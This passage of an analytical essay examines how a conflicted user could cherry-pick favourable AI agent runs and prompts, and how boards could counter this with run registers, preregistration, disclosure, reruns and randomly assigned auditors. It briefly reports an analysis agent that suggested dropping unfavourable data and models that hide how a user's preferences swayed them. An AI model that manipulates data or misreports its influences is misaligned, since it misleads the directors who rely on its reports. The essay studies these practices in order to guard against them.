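The board loses because a favourable report is now weaker evidence that the deal is good. Suppose the directors initially think the deal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each run favours a good deal 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. A favourable report from a single run should raise their confidence that the deal is good to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the user picked the report from five hidden runs, a good deal would almost always have produced at least one favourable report, but a bad deal would have done so 67% of the time. The directors' confidence should then be only 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%.

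| Hidden runs | Chance that a bad deal gets a favourable report | Confidence the report justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

Directors who don't know about the other runs will be 80% confident when they should be 60% confident. But if directors assume there were five runs and will only buy when they are at least 70% sure, no favourable report can persuade them, even when the finance chief ran the agent only once and the deal is excellent.

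The missing reports would greatly change the board's estimate. With these numbers, each favourable run multiplies the odds of a good deal by four and each unfavourable run divides them by four. If the board learned that only one of the five runs had favoured the deal, the odds would be 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. With only the favourable report to go on, the probability is 60%.

### Correlated runs, new prompts and other models

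Real runs aren't fully independent, because they share a model and a set of files. If every run gave the same answer, the finance chief would gain nothing by rerunning the agent, and a bad deal would still get a favourable report 20% of the time. If all five runs matched half the time and were independent the other half, the figure would be about 44%. Correlation also makes honest reruns less useful as evidence, because the board learns no more from five reports that are effectively copies than from one.

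How much runs differ depends on the task. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that AI agents given the same task and data could reach different conclusions, though it tested only one task. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 runs by four models on three datasets, one of them about whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but the verdict still often reversed between independent runs.

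The finance chief has more answers to choose from if she can also change the prompt. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible and others a prompt that encouraged them to hunt for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second prompt, depending on the dataset. Just calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. Switching models added variation too.

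In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Depending on the combination, the estimates moved strongly towards the number, away from it or not at all. She notes that a researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present them as a check on each other. A finance chief could do the same with three favourable valuations, and the board would probably find them more convincing than one.

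However, a loaded prompt doesn't always change the underlying numbers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* tested a prompt that told agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. Over 20 runs for each agent and prompt, the share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, both within the margin of error. Only Claude Code changed its verdicts. These results are more reassuring for a director who checks the calculations than for one who reads only the recommendation.

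Some users already steer agents like this at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. One user asked it to look for "valid reasons" to remove a date from the data, and in a number of sessions the agent itself suggested dropping unfavourable days. Analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches, but an agent removes that limit.

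Statistical corrections for an agent's own searching don't solve this problem. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a method that replays the agent with a fixed prompt, so it can replay the agent's choices but not the finance chief's. They explicitly exclude users who revise the prompt after seeing results.

### Shopping for credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds have had a similar opportunity for decades. A credit rating agency rates a bond by how likely it is to default, and the company selling the bond, called the issuer, pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes how an issuer typically paid an agency only if the rating was published, and could go to another agency if it disliked the first one's rating. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

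Shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency reports honestly. Bolton and colleagues summarise a model of this by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in which noisier ratings give issuers more scope to shop and to take advantage of naive investors. Likewise, an agent whose valuations vary more from run to run gives the finance chief a wider range of answers to choose from.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, investors can be worse off with two competing agencies than with one. A second agency could give them more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Consistent with this, they cite field evidence that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. This doesn't prove that shopping caused the decline, because agencies may also have inflated their ratings to win customers.

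In 2008 the New York Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever the rating. Bolton and colleagues find that this removes the agencies' incentive to inflate ratings but doesn't stop shopping, because the issuer can still buy several ratings and publish the best. They therefore argue that issuers should have to disclose every rating they request. AI developers already charge for a run whether or not the customer likes the answer, as Cuomo wanted the agencies to do, but the finance chief can still run the agent several times and keep the preferred answer.

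### Shopping for audit opinions

Some companies change auditors to get a more favorable opinion, even though this takes more effort than rerunning an agent and investors can see the change. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* quotes the SEC's 1988 definition of opinion shopping as looking for an auditor who will support an accounting treatment that helps the company meet its targets, even if the treatment might make the accounts less reliable.

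Much of the research concerns going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Researchers can't observe what a different auditor would have written, so they estimate the chance of a warning if the company stays with its auditor and if it switches, then check whether companies tend to choose the option that makes a warning less likely. According to CFO, a study of distressed US companies found that most did, and received fewer warnings as a result. The American Accounting Association, which published the study, says this shopping also led to more misstatements in company accounts. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* found that distressed companies still shopped successfully for opinions between 2004 and 2015, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

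But some companies that seek a second opinion deserve a more favorable one. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that US companies also avoided warnings by moving to a different office of the same audit firm. The companies that succeeded were more often at low risk of bankruptcy, tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms, and later reported higher-quality earnings than those that failed to avoid a warning. Some had probably left an overcautious auditor. A finance chief can also have good reasons to rerun an agent, for instance if it misread a balance sheet, so a ban on reruns would be too crude, but the board needs to know when they happen.

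### Registering the question, the model and the prompt

The company could make the finance chief register her question, model and prompt before the first run. Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers who experiment on AI agents would record the exact version of the model, the full text of the prompt, the settings, and the rules for excluding faulty answers. Researchers who plan to try several models or prompts would have to list them all in advance and report every result.

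A company can turn rerunning into a safeguard by registering several runs in advance. Suppose the lawyer commits to five runs and the board gets the majority verdict. With the earlier numbers, and if the runs are independent, a majority would favour a bad deal only about 6% of the time. A favourable majority would raise the board's confidence that the deal is good from 50% to 94%, compared with 80% for a single honest run.

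The obvious way for the finance chief to cheat is to try twenty prompts in private, then register the one that gives the most flattering answer. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Cheating this way is easiest with a consistent agent. If the answer depends mostly on the prompt, a few trials will show the finance chief which one to register, but an erratic agent may give a different answer in the official run.

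*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests preventing rehearsals by having researchers register a set-up, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The paper tests this on two tasks where any finding had to be false, such as detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Among set-ups that produced a false finding on one model, 17 of 23 on one task and 32 of 44 on the other did not produce one on the next model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, and a buyer spending $400 million could probably wait that long.

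Waiting for a new model without registering would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after their own registration still produced a false finding with at least one set-up. The protocol also does not remove more than a quarter of the false findings, and both tasks were two-way classifications, which are much simpler than a valuation.

A user could also register many set-ups privately and reveal only the one that gave the answer they wanted. Thomas and colleagues note that the public registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, and that another, OSF, makes entries public after a delay. A company can't publish its acquisition plans, but the lawyer could show the directors every entry.

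### Counting the runs

A run register would record each run when it starts, so that the finance chief can't hide a run by stopping it halfway. To reveal tampering, the software could add to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it. If anyone altered or deleted an earlier entry, the code in the next entry would no longer match. The lawyer would need to keep a copy of the latest code, because otherwise the finance chief could delete entries from the end without leaving a trace.

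The count is more useful if the board also knows the maximum. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse an expert who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and reveal only the helpful results. The secret tests damage the expert's credibility only when the audience doesn't know how many were possible. If everyone knows the limit is three, the expert can show three results to prove that none are missing. A cap on runs would therefore also help a finance chief with a good deal to convince a suspicious board.

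The user could get around both the count and the cap with a second account. She could use a personal subscription, a colleague's login or another developer's model to find a prompt that gives the answer she wants, and then make one official run. The register would correctly show a single run. The company could make rehearsals elsewhere less realistic by keeping the rival's private financial accounts in a system that only the registered agent can read. But her own team wrote the forecasts, so she would still have much of the material. Assigning the agent at random would stop her from choosing a model likely to give the answer she wants, but she could still rerun the one she gets.

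### Reporting every result

Even a legal duty to report all results may not work unless someone enforces it. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found only 40.9% of clinical trials legally required to report their results did so within the one-year deadline. The lawyer could avoid relying on the finance chief by having the system automatically send each report to the board.

She could then skew the results by adding runs. If three runs with a neutral prompt reject the deal, she can add a dozen with a prompt more favourable to it and truthfully say that most runs supported the deal. The board should therefore see the results grouped by prompt, with the prompts attached. Bertran and colleagues likewise recommend publishing the exact prompts and the whole spread of results.

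She could also dismiss unfavourable runs as faulty, so somebody else has to decide which ones count. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, an AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 53% to 57% of the runs whose prompts encouraged a search for support, and 21% to 23% of the rest. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the prompts on the verdicts but didn't eliminate it. The team behind the A/B testing agent now also audits finished sessions for requests to search for significant results or exclude data after the fact.

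### Letting the board rerun the question

The directors could have someone rerun the question for them instead of depending on her records. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have done. Agents with opposing beliefs, and some with none, analyze the same data many times, and a reviewer discards the analyses with serious errors. The m-value is twice the share of the remaining results that are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. If 4 of the 200 remaining valuations were $400 million or more, a reported valuation of $400 million would have an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

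Miao and colleagues applied this method to human researchers' analyses of the immigration data, at a cost of about $100. If the researchers had reported typical results, about 5% of the results would have had m-values below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, and the share was 40% among statistically significant results, which suggests that many of the researchers reported selectively.

The finance chief can't get around this check with a second account, because it compares her report with new runs that she doesn't control. The comparison depends on the agents and prompts that the board's side chooses, though two different agents agreed on whether a human result was extreme in 93% of cases. An unusual valuation can also be right, for instance if only one run noticed a pending lawsuit. And if all the new runs use the finance chief's inflated forecasts, $400 million will look ordinary.

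## Does disclosing the conflict help those who rely on the conclusion?

Telling the directors about the finance chief's bonus would take far less work than building a barrier around the agent or rerunning its valuation. Disclosure could help because readers who know about a conflict can trust the conclusion less, and because people who have to reveal a conflict may behave better, or avoid the conflict, to save themselves embarrassment.

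Discounting conflicted advice is harder than it sounds. Cain points out in the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that readers have to estimate how much the conflict influenced the adviser and then correct for it. For disclosure to help, it also must not cause new harm that readers fail to correct.

### Coin jars and house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In their experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggested value, and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess.

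Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more the further the estimator overshot the true value, which gave them a conflict of interest. For half of these advisers, the estimator saw a note disclosing the conflict in large bold type under the suggestion.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
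| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4, but the average distance between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, so the estimators' extra caution didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew significantly, but the fall in their earnings was just short of significance (p = 0.052).

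The jars were an awkward test, though, because people tended to undervalue them. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value, and ignoring it could make them less accurate. The average jar held $18.16, almost exactly the average guess after a disclosure, but individual guesses varied widely.

A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem because participants were better at valuing houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers suggested an average price of $236,138 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it, although they privately valued the houses at about $203,000 to $204,000 in both cases. According to Cain, estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, but still earned over a third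 less per house.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) followed up this work, and a direct replication in 2019 again found that advice was more biased after disclosure. The replication found little or no effect on the estimators' guesses, accuracy or discounting, though estimators earned less with disclosure when the original and the replication were analysed together. The evidence that disclosure worsens advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it misleads the people advised.

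Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerate more. They may inflate their advice because they expect readers to discount it, or they may feel less guilty about exaggerating because they have given fair warning. For either reason, a finance chief who has declared her bonus could give the agent rosier forecasts than she otherwise would. None of these experiments used an AI adviser, so they can't show whether an agent that knows about the disclosure would also exaggerate.

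### When disclosure improves advice

The advisers in those experiments couldn't refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advisees, who saw only a small corner of it, had to guess the number. When advisers couldn't refuse the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

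In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and a larger one that rewarded overestimates. Without disclosure, 63% chose the payment for overestimates. When they knew the advisee would learn of their choice, 33% did. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who guessed within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who turned down the larger payment gave an ethical reason.

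In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure: 39% of advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure, 23% with voluntary disclosure and 16% with mandatory disclosure. But advisees in the voluntary group learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. A board that receives a report with no disclosure may not notice that anything is missing.

In the acquisition, it matters when the finance chief discloses her bonus. If she has to declare it before anyone commissions the report, the company can give the job to somebody else, or she may prefer to hand it over. A declaration that first appears on the finished report comes too late for either.

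Punishment can also make disclosure more effective. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let investors decide how much to invest based on an adviser's recommendation, and let some of them pay to have the adviser penalised for bad advice. Disclosure alone didn't increase the bias in the advice, but it didn't reduce it enough either. When investors knew about the conflict and could punish the adviser, the advice became much less biased and the investors' estimates became more accurate.

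Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that dishonesty is unrealistically easy to detect in the experiments favourable to disclosure. Church and Kuang's advisers knew the range in which the true value lay, so any suggestion outside it was plainly wrong, and an investor who asked for a penalty was certain to get it. Outside the laboratory, advisers can usually defend a biased opinion and may sincerely believe it. Concern for reputation may not solve the problem either. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in another coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

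The acquisition valuation is closer to Cain's experiments than to Church and Kuang's, because a price of $400 million may be too high and still defensible. Even if the directors knew about the finance chief's bonus, they would struggle to show that she had slanted the valuation.

Directors may also hesitate to act on what they know. Cain and Banker describe research in which people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could reject the advice privately. A board could therefore discuss the report and vote on it after the finance chief has left the room.

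Disclosure is more useful to people who can also get advice elsewhere. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated and extended the coin-jar research and found that disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when an unbiased adviser was also available. Disclosure could hurt laypeople when the conflicted advice wasn't biased, presumably because they discounted good advice. Robertson also found that people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so the directors shouldn't have to rely on instinct to decide when to ask for a second valuation.

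### How much readers discount

Investors in the 1990s had a lot of experience with conflicted advice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, examined how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange reacted to analysts' ratings. An earlier version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), uses trades under $20,000 as a proxy for individuals and trades over $50,000 as a proxy for institutions. For each group, it then measures whether buyers or sellers were unusually eager to trade on the day of a rating and the day after.

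Large traders treated each rating as if it were one level lower. They bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted ratings further when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's securities. Small traders took the ratings literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold", and they reacted no less strongly to favourable ratings when the analyst's bank was an underwriter. Over the following year, the shares bought in large trades returned 4 to 5 percentage points more than those bought in small ones.

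Part of the explanation may be that small traders found it harder to learn which analysts were affiliated. But over 95% of all ratings were "hold" or better, so they could have seen that "buy" ratings were common without knowing any analyst's affiliation. They could also have looked for analysts at firms that never underwrote securities, which were easy to identify, yet they showed no unusual reaction to those analysts' recommendations.

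The main data end in July 2001, before firms had to disclose conflicts in every report, so they can't show what disclosure would have changed. The later finding that retail investors bought analysts' good and bad top picks alike suggests disclosure didn't change enough. Cain expects disclosure to work best for people who meet the same kind of conflict repeatedly and know how far to discount the advice, such as institutional investors. Company directors are financially sophisticated, but most vote on few acquisitions, and even fewer that an AI agent has valued.

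When somebody puts a conflict directly in front of readers, they do react. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they believed various research findings, then told them about a conflict and asked how it changed their view. Trust fell by 28% on average. These are answers to a survey rather than decisions with money at stake, but the differences between conflicts are informative:

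| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| A company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results | −52% |
| A company supplied private data and waived that right | +12% |

Readers responded strongly to whether an interested party controlled the results, but a fee a hundred times larger had little effect on them. They seem to care more about whether that party could interfere than about how much it stood to gain.

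Readers may be right to discount conflicted research. Barrios and colleagues also pooled reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results in the sponsor's favour. Among observational studies, where researchers have many choices to make, the odds of such a result were 22 times higher with industry sponsorship. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials. The right discount therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the method allows, and analysts have a lot of freedom when they value a company.

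### A disclosure for an agent's report

The directors therefore need to know how the agent reached its answer as well as who gains from it. With some invented details, a disclosure for the acquisition might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Can the directors verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the report | The finance chief, who also set up the agent | Yes, from the company's account records |
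| Her stake | A $600,000 bonus if the purchase closes | Yes for the bonus, from her contract, but not for hopes of promotion |
| Instructions | Full text attached, including standing instructions and saved memory | Yes for the official account, but not for conversations between staff |
| Model | Exact version, settings and tools | Yes, from the developer's records, but these don't reveal the model's own leanings |
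| Sources supplied | The rival's accounts for three years and the finance team's forecasts, with a list of documents the agent requested and didn't get | Partly, since the directors can open the files but can't see what nobody mentioned |
| Number of runs | Five, with all five valuations attached | Only if the system records every run, and not for runs on other accounts |
| Control over drafts | The finance chief read two drafts and asked for one change | Yes, if she made the request in writing within the system |

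The number of runs is probably the most useful entry, because the directors can use it to judge how far to discount a report that the finance chief picked from several. Disclosing the $600,000 bonus lets them judge only which way the report might be biased.

A vaguer disclosure would be easier to produce, since a company could print the same general notice on every agent's report, like the one SIFMA proposes for brokerages. But an experiment described in Cain's dissertation gives little reason to expect such a notice to help. He and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a general warning that the suggestion might come from someone trying to influence them. The warning had no detectable effect, and their answers still shifted toward the suggestions.

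More specific warnings that somebody wanted the student to answer too high or too low didn't help either. This is a problem for the detailed disclosure too, since directors who have read "$400 million" may stay close to that figure whatever they read about it in the table.

Giving the directors a second figure to compare with the valuation should help more than another warning. For instance, the company's lawyer could have the agent repeat the valuation using the rival's past growth rate instead of the finance team's forecasts. If the result drops from $400 million to $345 million, the directors can see that $55 million of the price depends on numbers from the person with the bonus. They would then have to decide only whether they believe the rival will grow faster than before, without guessing how much her interest had affected the forecasts.

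The first page should include this comparison, the bonus and the number of runs, because few directors will read twenty pages of instructions. The full instructions are still worth attaching for anyone who wants to check them or later has to investigate the deal.

### What a signature adds

The US certificate of personal views was a reasonable check on analysts who recommended shares they privately despised, but it works badly when an agent did the analysis. An analyst who finds the agent's report convincing can truthfully sign, even though the view came from the report. The signature gives readers almost no evidence beyond the report itself. A certificate from the agent would be even weaker evidence, because models rarely acknowledge that a user's preferences have affected their answers.

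The Securities Association of China has told brokerages to set up internal controls for AI-generated research, according to 李 (2026) in the Securities Times column *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* ("AI is an assistant, not a stand-in; analysts are still responsible for research reports"). The association forbids analysts from directly adopting unverified data, views, projections or conclusions from AI. Some analysts had put their names to reports containing industry figures and policy announcements that AI had made up.

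李 argues that analysts should now write less and check more, by tracing each figure to its source, testing the logic and reassessing the main assumptions behind a forecast. The analyst who signs the report remains responsible for it. These checks should catch invented facts. They are less likely to catch a slant, because an agent can slant a valuation by selecting genuine figures that suit the finance chief.

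The value of a signature depends on how often the signer would refuse. The human reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study passed 31 of 40 agents' reports, or 78%. Suppose a signer approves 95% of sound valuations and 78% of slanted ones, and half of all valuations are sound. The signature should raise a director's confidence from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.78), or about 55%. If the signer instead rebuilds the main calculations from the original documents, and so approves only 20% of slanted valuations, it should raise confidence to about 83%. (The 78% is a rough guide at best, because those reviewers were looking for serious errors rather than slant.)

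That second kind of signature is expensive because a person may need days to check what an agent produced in minutes. Under pressure to cut costs, which 李 says Chinese brokerages now face, signers will be tempted to skim. Skimming could be easier to spot if signers had to state on the certificate what they did, for example "I traced 40 of the 60 figures that affect the price to their original documents." A director can then judge how much to rely on the signature, and a colleague can repeat some of the checks.

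A signature also gives the company somebody to hold responsible, since it can't practically hold an agent responsible. But if the finance chief certifies only that $400 million is her honest opinion, Cain and Banker's objection applies, because nobody can prove that it wasn't. She should instead certify facts about the process: that she ran the agent five times, supplied the listed files and used no other account to rehearse. Her signature won't prevent a secret sixth run, but if one turns up later, the board can show that her statement was false without proving what she believed about the price.

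## Who should choose, pay and check the agent?

A finance chief who signs an honest statement about the process has still chosen the agent, paid for it and decided what it would read. The board could take those responsibilities away from her. That would be unusual even with human assessors, since companies normally hire the people who audit their accounts or rate their bonds. The best evidence on what happens when companies don't hire their own assessors comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

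### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have auditors measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a market in which auditors had little financial incentive to do honest work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

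Gujarat already had rules against this. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certification for false reports. The researchers and the regulator tried something stronger. They took all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

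1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

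The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these factories, without warning the auditors.

The old system missed most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

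| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

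The factories changed their behaviour too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

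### Which parts of the package mattered

This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of the bank rules, because random assignment rules out explanations such as a market slump. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

The accuracy bonus started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Just as it began, reported pollution at the new-system factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The timing suggests that the bonus contributed, though something else might have changed at the same moment. There is also a hint that the repeat visits mattered. Audit firms whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate at old-system factories, apparently because they realised that someone might check those readings too.

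The data don't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment, and each probably depends on the other. Lenient auditors will get more work if the factory still chooses, even when a central fund pays. An auditor the factory didn't choose will still invent readings if the fee is too low to cover the tests. Repeat visits alone would do little to deter auditors whose next job depends on a reputation for leniency. A company that copied only the cheapest part of the package shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

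### A version for the acquisition

The board could give the job to a committee of directors who gain nothing from the deal. The committee would keep a list of, say, four acceptable models and draw one at random for each major decision. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, but an agent can read the books in minutes, so the committee could make a new draw every time.

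Central payment matters even though an agent earns nothing, because the company that sells the agent earns money from it. Suppose a software firm sells a valuation agent to finance chiefs, who decide each year whether to renew. The firm has the same reason as Gujarat's auditors to become known for leniency. The committee should therefore hold the contract and decide on renewals.

It should also set the agent's computing budget. A finance chief who lets the agent run for only ten minutes may get work as poor as the 24,000-rupee audits in Gujarat.

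She could also avoid the agent by writing the assessment herself. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty factories under the old system. The board could prevent this by refusing to vote on any purchase above $50 million without a report from an agent that the committee chose.

Directors may not be neutral either, particularly if the chief executive sits on the board and favors the deal. An outside body could choose the agent instead, as independent consultants under the Global Settlement chose which outside research the banks had to buy. An accounting firm could choose the agent for an ordinary company, though it might also hope to win other business from that company.

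A public body has no such business to win, but it can come under political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently began receiving informal reports from staff at the US government's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

### What cheap reruns can check

The colleges in Gujarat took new samples from the same chimneys and outlets instead of just checking the auditors' arithmetic. Redoing an agent's report could likewise mean gathering the evidence again or only checking the agent's work, and the difference matters a great deal.

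| What the checker repeats | What this can expose |
|---|---|
| The same instructions, model and files | A lucky or hand-picked run |
| The same files, with neutral instructions and another developer's model | Loaded wording or a convenient choice of model |
| The valuation, using documents straight from the rival | Missing or flattering documents |
| Interviews with the rival's customers and staff | Facts that nobody wrote down |

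The first two checks cost very little. Suppose a large company produces 100 agent-written assessments a year, and a human expert charges $5,000 to redo one. Having experts redo a fifth of them, the same share as in Gujarat, would cost $100,000. Rerunning all 100 twenty times each would cost $3,360 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, or about $34,000 if a valuation cost ten times as much. Even at the higher price, the company could spend another $50,000 on having experts examine the ten reports that differ most from their reruns, and the total would still be less than $100,000.

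The third and fourth checks need people, and the rival has to cooperate. Reruns can't correct the finance team's forecasts, so the company should spend much of what it saves on collecting evidence, which still requires expensive human work.

A 20% sample also works better when there are many items to check. A Gujarat auditor took many readings a year, so the colleges were bound to repeat some of them. A finance chief who makes one large acquisition would have a four in five chance of avoiding a check. The company should check every large deal and keep random sampling for routine decisions.

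Routine decisions can still reveal a pattern. One valuation above the middle of its reruns proves nothing, but eight in a row would give the committee good reason to ask what those eight had in common. If honest reports are equally likely to land above or below the middle, the chance of such a run is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. A checking agent wouldn't benefit from a bribe, but it can miss the same errors as the first agent if both run on the same model. This is a reason to use models from different developers for at least some of the reruns.

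### AI developers and the auditors they hire

The committee has to rely on what developers publish about their models when it draws up its list. A developer is in much the same position as the finance chief. It controls the model, most of the test results and the people who ran the tests, and it benefits if outsiders conclude that the model is safe.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 and in December agreed on deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by the same date.

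Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The published commitments don't include random assignment, a common fund or repeat checks. They are still better than having no outside auditor, and a board committee that takes its review seriously could ask for more.

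In a Gujarat-style version, the six companies would pay into one fund, and a body they don't control would assign the auditors and have a second firm redo part of the work. The main obstacle is probably the shortage of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, while only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. If the body can choose from only two or three, each developer will soon know all of them well.

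One advantage of a small market is that each auditor has a more valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this but doubt that reputation is enough, given the record of American auditing and credit ratings, where a few large firms dominate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recently assessed a developer without taking its money. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including data on benchmark scores and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research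 caused most of the acceleration.

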